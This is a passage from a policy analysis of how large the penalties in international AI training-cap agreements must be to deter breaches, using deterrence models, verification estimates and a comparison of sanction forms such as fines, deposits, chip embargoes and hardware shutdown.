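| **A breaches** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the two states had to choose only once, both would breach, since each does better by breaching, whatever the other does. Each would then get 2 instead of the 6 it would get if both complied. Repeating the choice every year changes this. Suppose each state complies until the other breaches and then never complies again. A state that breaches now gains 4 this year, because it gets 10 instead of 6, but loses 4 every year after that, because it gets 2 instead of 6.

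How much that future loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. A yearly loss of L, starting next year and lasting for ever, is worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to L × δ / (1 − δ). The state complies if:

G ≤ L × δ / (1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ G / (G + L)

With a gain of 4 and a yearly loss of 4, δ has to be at least 0.5. A patient government with a discount factor of 0.9 would lose 36 in future benefits to gain 4 now, so it complies. At 0.4, the future loss is worth only 2.7, so the government breaches. The lost cooperation serves as S, so imperfect detection weakens it in the same way. If the other state discovers a breach with probability p, the condition becomes δ ≥ G / (G + pL). The required discount factor rises to 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.91 when p is 0.1.

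The discount factor must also include the chance that the relationship will last. If a government values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's but sees a one-in-five chance that the treaty will collapse by then for other reasons, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That is high enough to deter a breach if the other side discovers half of all breaches, but not if it discovers only a quarter, when the factor must be at least 0.8.

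Ending cooperation permanently is a drastic response, especially if the evidence might be wrong. A temporary suspension can be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection probability of one-half, the violator has to lose at least 8 from the suspension. It loses 6.8 over two years and 9.8 over three, so a three-year suspension is enough. The injured state loses just as much during those years, so it has a reason to end the suspension early.

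In this game, suspending cooperation means that both states exceed the cap. As with WTO-style retaliation, they would do better to suspend something else, such as trade. The penalty must also still hurt the violator after it has gained what it wanted. Suppose the forbidden model gives A such a lead that it gets 7 a year even after B stops complying. A then gets 10 this year instead of 6, and 7 in every later year instead of 6, so no discount factor would make it comply. Finke makes a similar point, that reputation matters only while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others. B would need either a penalty that A's lead could not offset or a way to stop the training run before it finished.

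## Estimating the gain from a forbidden training run and the chance of catching it

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on what the violator expects to gain (G) and the probability of detection (p). For a training run, it also depends on the probability of interruption (q), the chance that the other parties discover the run in time to stop it before the violator benefits. Nobody has measured any of these for AI. Recent verification research gives some idea of p and q, but the largest parts of G have no price.

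### What a violator might gain

Extra sales are the easiest part of the gain to estimate. A company with a forbidden model could outsell its rivals until they caught up. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Suppose a forbidden model gives its owner a lead of that length and adds $20 billion a year in sales, half of which goes on running costs. The lead is then worth between $5 billion and $7.5 billion. If the extra sales are instead $100 billion a year, it is worth between $25 billion and $37.5 billion.

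A company can get the full commercial gain from a forbidden model only by selling it openly, which makes discovery likely. A government that keeps the model for its army and intelligence services gives up those sales but is harder to catch.

The military gain could be much larger. A better model might find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, sift intercepted messages or speed up weapons design. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that leaders on both sides describe the stakes as enormous. Dario Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and Trump said that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten political security and critical infrastructure. These statements suggest that either government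 might value a lead highly, but they don't show how highly, and each speaker was also defending a policy.

The amount a government gives up to protect its lead in AI is a rough minimum for how much it values that lead. If limits on chip exports cost American companies $10 billion a year in lost profit and the US government keeps the limits anyway, it presumably values its lead at $10 billion a year or more. This estimate is loose because the officials who decide don't bear the loss and may have other reasons for the limits.

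How long the lead lasts can matter more than its yearly value. A lead worth $20 billion a year is worth $15 billion if it lasts nine months, but $200 billion if it never ends and the government values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. Drafters would have to multiply that $200 billion by the chance of a permanent lead, so a chance of one in ten would add $20 billion to G. Nobody knows what that chance is. A government that believes the winner will dominate everyone else may put G above any penalty the others could impose.

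Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how sensitive the gain is to such beliefs. He models a pause in frontier development between two countries, one six months behind the other. Each values its own survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at a further 4. If both keep to the pause, each gets 2.5. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the violator gets 3.2, a gain of 0.7. The gain is limited because the violator also pays for the development and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4. With his formulas, the gain falls to zero if control is worth 2 and triples to 2.1 if control is worth 8.

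### What inspectors could see

Chips are the best place to start looking. They are physical objects, so they are harder to copy than data and algorithms, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that the parties could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

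Chips already in use are a harder problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a thousand of those could be enough to break the MIRI draft's cap within two weeks. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the total, although it looked only for the largest sites.

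A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a large cooling plant, which satellites can see. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can also help, though a steady load of that size could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Researchers estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

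*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes inspecting suspect sites, backed by satellite images and suppliers' records, and checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with employees to be effective, because these methods have worked elsewhere and can reveal many kinds of breach. A small project, however, employs fewer people who might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for the related task of enforcing limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects.

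None of this work gives an overall value for p. Combining detection methods helps if they are independent. Three methods that each have a 30% chance of finding a site have a 66% chance between them, but if all three depend on the same tip-off, the chance is still 30%. The other parties also have to prove the breach. A government that learned of a run from a spy might be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

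Drafters will therefore have to choose values for the chance of detection and test them. They might try 0.9 for a run in a large, known data centre and 0.2 for one on a small undeclared cluster. If the violator gains 100 and keeps it even when caught, the penalty would have to be 111 in the first case and 500 in the second.

### Whether anyone can verify compliance

Sacks doubts that anyone could check Chinese promises on AI. According to Associated Press, he said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and warned against handing "the whole ball game" to China. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he also thinks fears about AI have become a "panic". He therefore has less reason than others to accept an imperfect system.

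Scher and Thiergart had reached a different conclusion two years earlier. They judged that many possible agreements could probably be verified, even if governments needed this very soon. But verification would require strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection, and most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, notes that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately, under an arrangement like that in the START nuclear weapons treaty. In the same week as Sacks's remark, Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

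Experts disagree most about devices built into or attached to chips to report what the chips are doing. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Sacks is right that the United States can't verify a promise if China refuses to admit inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart don't claim otherwise. If China does admit them, his claim looks too strong for large data centres, although it may hold for small hidden clusters. Detection also doesn't have to be certain to deter a breach, as long as the other parties can impose a large enough penalty.

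### Adding the chance of stopping the run

A secret run can end in three ways. The other parties may stop it before it pays off, which happens with probability q, and the violator then pays the penalty S and gains nothing. They may discover it too late, with probability p − q, so that the violator pays S but keeps G. Or they may never prove it, with probability 1 − p, and the violator keeps G and pays nothing. It therefore keeps its gain with probability 1 − q and pays with probability p, so it has no reason to breach if:

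p × S ≥ (1 − q) × G

Suppose G is 100 and p is 0.6. If the others never stop a run in time, q is 0 and the penalty has to be at least 167. If they stop half of all runs, the minimum penalty falls to 83. They can't stop a run they haven't discovered, so q can't exceed 0.6, and the minimum penalty can't fall below 67.

The time available depends on the size of the run and the number of chips. The table gives the training time for H100s running at full speed.

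| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |

If inspectors need a month to get into a suspect site, they can't interrupt most of these runs. They would do better to find the cluster while the violator is still building it. Detection can still help after training ends, because a military may need months to test a model and put it to use. Until then, the other parties to the agreement can prevent much of the gain if they find every copy.

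Stopping a run may also remove only part of the gain. Suppose the other parties interrupt a run, but the violator keeps a saved copy worth 40% as much as the finished model. With q at 0.5, the penalty has to rise from 83 to 117. A treaty that requires a party to stop training should therefore also require it to hand over or delete the saved copies.

### When the winner is beyond punishment

The formula assumes that the others can still impose S after a late discovery, but a violator with a decisive lead may be beyond their reach. In the extreme case, they can impose a penalty only on runs they stop in time, and the rule becomes:

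q × S ≥ (1 − q) × G

The next table compares the two cases, again with G at 100 and p at 0.6.

| Chance of stopping the run (q) | Penalty needed if the others can punish after a late discovery | Penalty needed if they can't |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 167 | No penalty is enough |
| 0.1 | 150 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 117 | 233 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 67 |

In the last column, late discovery has no value, because evidence that arrives after the violator has won doesn't deter anyone, however convincing it is. The parties should therefore spend their money on finding runs sooner. Doubling the penalty at q = 0.1 would leave the required penalty at 900, while raising q to 0.3 would cut it by about three-quarters.

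*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this situation with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that strikes first risks retaliation from whatever weapons survive. A first strike is worthwhile only if its prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the rival. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed 120 when π is 0.5 and 1,000 when π is 0.1. The threat of retaliation therefore discourages attack. In the paper's AI race, the first country to build an AI that matches or exceeds general human ability, and does what that country wants, dominates all the others and leaves them unable to retaliate.

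That dominance is an assumption that may be wrong. In one of Gan's simulations, the trailing country secretly overtakes a leader that keeps to a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead is decisive only if the country holding it can use it to secure a lasting advantage before losing it.

Gan's game also assumes that nobody can punish a successful breakout. If a country discovers a rival's secret advance in time, it resumes its own development, and the violator ends up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have had from cooperating. That loss of 1.5 acts as the penalty. With a gain of 0.7, the second rule above gives:

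q × 1.5 ≥ (1 − q) × 0.7

A 32% chance of timely discovery is therefore enough to deter a forbidden run, because it makes the attempt unprofitable on average. But a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that success rate to 10%, the parties would need about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example is more than three times what either party would agree to pay for.

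The time to respond also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. If monitoring didn't improve, the chance of timely discovery would fall from 32% to 17%, and the loss needed to deter a violation would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. The parties would therefore have to keep improving inspections or increase the penalty over time.

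A threat to resume a dangerous race may also not be credible. When Gan assumes a much higher risk of catastrophe, 80% if both countries race from the start, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after it discovers a breach. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. This is another reason to choose a penalty other than resuming training. Drafters can use Gan's reasoning, but they can't rely on his dates because all his numbers are illustrative.

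### What race models imply about penalties

Earlier models deal with companies or countries that cut corners on safety to win a race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can give up some safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster. Adding teams or making them more hostile can increase the danger. So can giving them more information about each other's progress, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. The model has no penalties, but this last result gives an inspectorate a reason to report whether a party has kept to the cap without revealing how capable its models are.

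*To regulate or not* (Han and co-authors, 2019) models developers who compete over many rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them to work faster. A developer who skips them has some chance of being caught, in which case it earns nothing that round. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives formulas for the payoffs in a race between two developers, who share the market in proportion to their speed.

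Suppose two developers share a market worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If both are safe, each earns 1. If only one is safe, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. If an unsafe developer who is caught loses only the round's earnings, the chance of getting caught must be at least 58% for a developer with a safe rival to do better by being safe too, leaving aside the final prize and the risk of disaster. If a caught developer also had to pay a fine of 2.4, a 29% chance would be enough.

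*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports a result by Han and co-authors that punishing all unsafe behaviour in this kind of race sometimes leaves society worse off. This can happen when the race is short, because the penalty also suppresses innovation that would have done more good than harm.

In a simplified case, careful development produces benefits of 100, while faster development produces 150 unless an accident destroys all the benefits. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the faster route is worth 135 on average, so a penalty that forces everyone to be careful reduces the average benefit by 35. If the chance is 50%, the faster route is worth only 75, and the same penalty raises the average benefit by 25. The two routes are equal when the chance is one in three. Harm to people outside the race would lower that threshold,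 and for a risk of extinction it would be close to zero.

For a training cap, the lesson is more about which runs to forbid than how heavily to punish them. If the cap covers many harmless runs, a penalty strong enough to deter everyone will also stop useful work. This mistake is hard to avoid because regulators rarely know the risk of a new technology in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores another design, in which developers choose whether to promise each other to act safely, and only those who break the promise are punished. A treaty is similar because it binds only the states that join. But it also leaves out the states most determined to race, and the danger from their models extends beyond their borders.

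### How AI differs from other things that treaties control

Existing agreements cover activities that differ from AI training in ways that affect G, p and q.

| | AI training | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Emissions | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of a breach** | Hours to months | Weeks to years | Days to months | Effects build up over decades | Immediate, but the gain builds up over time |
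| **Copying** | Almost free | Each weapon needs more material | Each batch needs more chemicals | None | None |
| **Civilian value** | Very high | Power and medicine | High for the ingredients, none for the weapons | High for the activities that cause them | Revenue and protection for local industry |
| **Reversibility** | Low once copies spread | Others can remove the material | Others can destroy stocks | Very low for carbon dioxide | High |
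| **Visibility** | High for large sites, low for small ones | Traces that inspectors can sample | Low for small plants | Fairly high at national level | Public |

**Speed** mainly affects q. A trade tribunal that takes years can still prevent the later gains from an unlawful tariff, but it would be too slow for a training run. If the delay reduces q from 0.5 to 0.1 in the earlier example, the penalty rises from 83 to 150.

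**Copying** and **reversibility** determine whether a late discovery is still useful. Inspectors who find undeclared enriched uranium can weigh it and ship it out of the country. If this removes 80% of the violator's gain even after a late discovery, then with p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, the penalty falls from 150 to 83. Inspectors who find a forbidden model can't be sure they have every copy, so drafters should assume the higher penalty for AI. Carbon dioxide is also very hard to remove, but no single year's emissions decide the outcome, and a treaty can charge for each extra tonne. A charge per FLOP would be harder to justify, because most of the gain may depend on completing one large run.

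**Civilian value** raises both the gain from a violation and the harm from a mistaken penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but leaves most of the chemical industry alone. A training cap forbids runs that could produce a useful medical or engineering model as well as a dangerous one, so G must include the violator's commercial profit. The parties also lose more if they wrongly shut down a lawful data centre, so they have reason to require stronger evidence before applying the heaviest penalties.

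Visibility affects p most directly. Governments publish their tariffs, so p is close to 1 for a tariff breach, and the penalty need only match the gain that the others can't prevent. For a small hidden training run, p might be 0.2, so the penalty must be five times as large for the same gain and q. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, but training a model leaves no comparable residue in the building.

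AI's dependence on chips from a few suppliers can partly offset these disadvantages. Greenhouse gases come from millions of engines, farms and factories, and many countries can make the ingredients of a chemical weapon. By contrast, a very large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a government may have to order from abroad months ahead. If suppliers report such orders, the other parties may be able to intervene before training begins, when the violator has gained nothing and the other parties can still impose the penalty.

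## Choosing what the penalty consists of and who bears it

The deterrence formulas give the size of the loss a violator must expect, but a treaty also has to specify what the violator loses, such as money, trade or chips. A nominal penalty of $10 billion may cost the violator far less. Some forms of penalty also hurt the parties that impose them, and only a few stop the training run.

Suppose a forbidden model would give its owner a commercial lead worth $5 billion, the low estimate reached earlier. If the other parties can prove half of such breaches but never stop a training run in time, the violator must lose $10 billion for each proven breach to offset the expected gain. The other parties could try to impose that loss in several ways.

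| Form | What sets its size | What the violator bears | Cost to the enforcers | Does it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | A sum of money | All of it if it pays, nothing if it refuses | Low | No, unless it grows daily |
| **Forfeited deposit** | A sum paid in beforehand | Nearly all of it | Low | No |
| **Tariffs and trade bans** | The value of the trade affected | Often a small part, because it can sell elsewhere | High | No |
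| **Frozen assets** | The amount and the length of the freeze | The use of the money | Low at first | No |
| **Chip and equipment embargo** | The quantity withheld and for how long | Less if it can smuggle chips or make its own | Lost sales | No, but it hinders later runs |
| **Surrendered or disabled hardware** | The number of chips and for how long | Nearly all of it | Low | Yes, if it covers every chip in use |
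| **Added inspections** | Their number and duration | Disruption and lost secrecy | Inspectors' time | Only if they find it early |
| **Loss of shared benefits** | The value of the benefits | Little if it has its own | None, or a saving | No |

### Fines and deposits

A fine wastes little, because the other parties gain what the violator loses and can pass it on to the victims, but it can be hard to collect. In October 2021, the EU's highest court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds that Poland was due to receive. A treaty body on AI could not do the same to the United States or China, because it would hold no comparable funds due to them.

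Deposits would create such a fund. Each party would place money with a custodian when it joined and forfeit some of it for a breach. If a state has an even chance of refusing to pay a fine, the fine must be $20 billion to cost it $10 billion on average, whereas a $10 billion deposit is enough. A complying party loses little if it keeps the interest on its deposit. Otherwise, at an interest rate of 4%, it loses $400 million a year.

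A party planning a breach would try to get its deposit back first. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal from the agreement, and a custodian should keep the deposit for at least that long, plus some time for breaches discovered late. The custodian would also have to be out of reach of every large party, which rules out most of the world's major banks.

A deposit covers only the gain the drafters sized it for. If a government valued a military lead at $100 billion, the deposit would have to be $200 billion, and few governments would hand over that much. Deposits are therefore more useful against smaller breaches and those made for commercial gain.

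### Trade and financial sanctions

Sanctions cost the violator much less than the value of the trade they block. Suppose the other parties stop buying $50 billion a year of its exports. It sells $40 billion of them elsewhere at a 10% discount, which costs it $4 billion. It stops producing the other $10 billion, which saves $7 billion in production costs, so it loses a further $3 billion. It loses $7 billion a year in total, so the sanctions have to last about 17 months to cost it $10 billion. If the treaty instead authorised sanctions on "$10 billion of trade", the violator would lose only $1.4 billion a year.

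Sanctioned countries can also get restricted goods through third countries. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found in *The Eurasian Roundabout* that after Western governments restricted exports to Russia in 2022, Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose, especially in goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. Countries that impose penalties also bear some of the cost. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore nearly the whole cost of the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018.

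Freezing assets is faster and at first cheaper. Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. But a freeze only denies the owner the use of the money. If the owner would have earned 4% a year, the countries imposing the penalty would have to freeze $250 billion for a year to cost the owner $10 billion. The freeze would also give other governments a reason to keep their reserves elsewhere.

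### What the record of economic sanctions shows

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. For each case, they scored from 1 to 4 how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, then counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. The 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases, or about a third, and the 2007 edition found the same rate in 204 cases. Sanctions succeeded in about half of the cases with modest demands, but in only about three in ten of those meant to weaken a country's military power.

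Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He found that force had settled 18 of the others, and he saw no evidence that the target had conceded in another eight. He thought six did not count as economic sanctions, mostly because they were trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. His count puts the success rate below 5%. Elliott replied that his test was too strict, since sanctions can contribute to a result without being its only cause.

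Most of the disagreement is about what sanctions achieve without force, and Pape's count is a useful warning on that point. But both counts understate the deterrent effect of sanctions, because they concentrate on cases where the target had already decided to hold out. Governments that give in to a threat usually do so before sanctions are imposed. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi therefore collected threats as well as imposed sanctions, and found 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. Daniel Drezner's 2003 study, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that targets conceded more then than after sanctions began. Vidigal made a similar argument about trade retaliation.

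Even these data leave out governments that never started a dispute because they expected sanctions. Nobody can count these cases of deterrence, which are what a treaty penalty is meant to produce.

A treaty penalty works if governments considering a breach can see that they would lose more than they would gain. It doesn't also have to change the violator's mind afterwards, which may be too late if a forbidden training run is finished. The economic damage sanctions do therefore matters more than how often they change a target's behaviour. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2023 that sanctions reduce a target's output per person by an average of 2.8% over the first two years. Most targets are much smaller than the countries that sanction them, so China or the United States would probably lose a smaller share. But China's economy produces roughly $19 trillion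 a year, and a commercial lead worth $10 billion would equal only about 0.05% of that, so broad sanctions could easily cost more than a company's lead is worth.

They are much less likely to outweigh a gain that a government regards as vital. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a weapon. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the programme continued.

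### Cutting off chips

An embargo on AI chips is more closely tied to the breach than a tariff on unrelated goods such as shoes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept inspections. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A state that came back into compliance could buy chips again.

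Belfield expects a chip embargo to hurt because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation goes out of date within months or a few years, so a developer has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. An embargo can shorten the lead that a forbidden model gives its owner, so it reduces the gain from a breach as well as punishing it. It would also not affect most of the economy, since the embargoed chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

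Drafters could size an embargo by how many chips it withholds and how long it lasts. Suppose a violator would have bought 400,000 chips a year and earned $10,000 more from each than it paid. The embargo costs the violator $4 billion a year, so it has to last two and a half years to reach $10 billion. The sellers lose little if other customers are waiting for the same chips. Withholding chip-making equipment takes longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can produce chips for many. For that reason, the MIRI draft treats sales of such equipment between parties more cautiously than sales of chips.

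American export controls on China are an example of such a penalty, although they don't respond to a treaty breach. They have been costly to the United States. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 study of US export controls in general, that affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and that their profits and employment fell.

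Belfield reported in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small by most assessments. But a year later, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is a small share of the world's chips and may not be enough for a lasting lead at the frontier, but breaking the MIRI draft's cap takes far fewer. DeepSeek trained V3, which exceeded that cap, on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules of the time. An embargo can therefore hold back the largest runs and still fail to prevent a run slightly above a low cap.

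The penalty would also fall unequally. Belfield points out that the companies at the supply chain's chokepoints are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the United States broke the cap, its allies would have to refuse to supply its companies, which is hard to imagine. China's access to the best chips is already restricted, so it has less to lose from an embargo. The threat would be stronger if the treaty first gave China access to chips in monitored data centres, which it would lose if it breached the treaty. China is also building its own supply chain, and every embargo gives it another reason to speed up.

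### Taking hardware away or switching it off

The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council, the body that governs the agreement, require a violator to give up AI hardware. This is a modest financial penalty. An H100 costs roughly $31,000, so losing a cluster of 10,000 would cost the owner about $310 million. The owner would have to surrender about 320,000 chips to lose $10 billion.

The greater effect is to stop the run. The violator may be able to resume it elsewhere if it has spare chips and a saved copy of the model, and the delay may not be long. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

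Switching chips off does the same thing without moving them. If an hour of an H100's time is worth $2, turning off 100,000 of them costs the owner $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. The speed of a shutdown matters more than this loss, because acting quickly can stop the training run. If the violator stands to gain $5 billion and the probability of detection is one-half, raising the chance of stopping the run from zero to 0.4 cuts the penalty needed from $10 billion to $6 billion.

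Article VII of the MIRI draft also requires operators to switch off hardware when inspectors can't establish that it is doing only permitted work. Nobody has to prove a breach first, so a party gains nothing by making its data centre hard to inspect. The article allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with licences. An authority would give each chip a budget of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down severely when it had used up the budget. Its owner would then need a new licence, which the authority could refuse. The chip would not need an internet connection. The paper compares such controls to payroll tax, which employers withhold before they pay wages, and compares seizing chips or fining a data centre to collecting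 unpaid tax later.

The technology for enforcing penalties through hardware is not ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that a software update could add licensing to existing chips within about a year, but skilled attackers might tamper with it or forge licences. Secure versions built into the hardware would take several years to develop. A developer might also evade limits on individual chips by dividing a large run into many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals generally depend on technical mechanisms, including hardware enforcement, that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

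If mechanisms for switching off a country's chips did exist, a rival that controlled them could shut down hospitals and banks that depend on lawful AI systems. Drafters could reduce this risk by limiting the mechanisms to clusters used for training, or by requiring more than one party's approval to use them.

### Inspections and shared benefits

Extra monitoring is the mildest response on the MIRI draft's list. It disrupts the violator's work and reduces its secrecy, but no sensible number of inspections would amount to a $10 billion loss. It is useful because it makes the next breach easier to catch. If closer monitoring raises the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty needed to deter another breach worth $5 billion falls from $10 billion to $6.25 billion. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory unless the Executive Council agrees to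 change the limit. Drafters could make the limit rise automatically for a party that has broken the rules.

A treaty can also give members benefits and withdraw them after a breach. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review recent proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and consider trade and shared benefits, such as access to AI technology, the most promising incentives for joining. If the benefits cost the other members money, excluding a violator saves them that money, so this is one of the few penalties they have no financial reason to lift early.

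Withholding shared benefits would most hurt countries that are behind in AI. A state with its own chips and leading companies would lose little, though it is best placed to carry out a forbidden training run. Members should also be careful about what they withhold, because cutting off a violator from safety research or accident warnings would make its model more dangerous to everyone.

### The missing amounts in draft AI agreements

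The draft agreements differ on what should happen after a breach, but none of them says how much the violator should lose.

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, an Executive Council that finds a violation may require more monitoring or limits on AI activities, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include force. The article doesn't match these responses to particular breaches, so a late report and a secret run could in principle lead to the same response. It borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also lets its governing bodies choose the response. The draft comes closest to a standard for penalties in its rules on research, which require each party to punish people and organisations within its own territory. Those penalties must be both "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and sufficient to deter. As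 the calculations for harm and gain have shown, these two requirements can call for different amounts, and the rules don't specify which should prevail.

Belfield's agreement has a single penalty, the loss of advanced chip imports, which lasts until the state complies. That gives a violator a reason to stop, but a state that finishes its training run and then accepts inspections might face only a short embargo. A fixed minimum length for the embargo would prevent this.

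Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers would need audits for models above a computing threshold. If public AI safety institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure its development paused. Leaving enforcement to those states would work if a company disobeyed, but not if a government did, because the treaty provides no penalty for a state that lets the work continue.

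Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet agreed standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, other states would have a strong reason to join. The penalty would grow with the violator's AI trade, so it could be severe for an exporter of AI services and close to zero for a government that secretly trained a model for its own army. Trager and co-authors chose trade partly because a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms, had worked better than others.

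Al Ramiah and colleagues mention fines for data centres as an example of enforcement but don't set a figure. One reason for such omissions is that some researchers, such as Koopmanschap and Barten, leave penalties to an agreement's institutions and address only what is technically feasible. Leaving the amount open also lets a council respond to unforeseen circumstances. But a government considering a breach can then hope for a mild response, especially if it has a seat on the council.

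### Sabotage and force as a last resort

Article XII of the MIRI draft goes further than the other proposals. It would allow a party to take "protective actions" against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, when there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence or are about to. These actions could include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The party would first use trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. Any protective action would have to be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians and end once the threat had gone. The party would publish its reasons, and the Executive Council would review the action.

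Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force anyway if they believed a rival was about to endanger everyone. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

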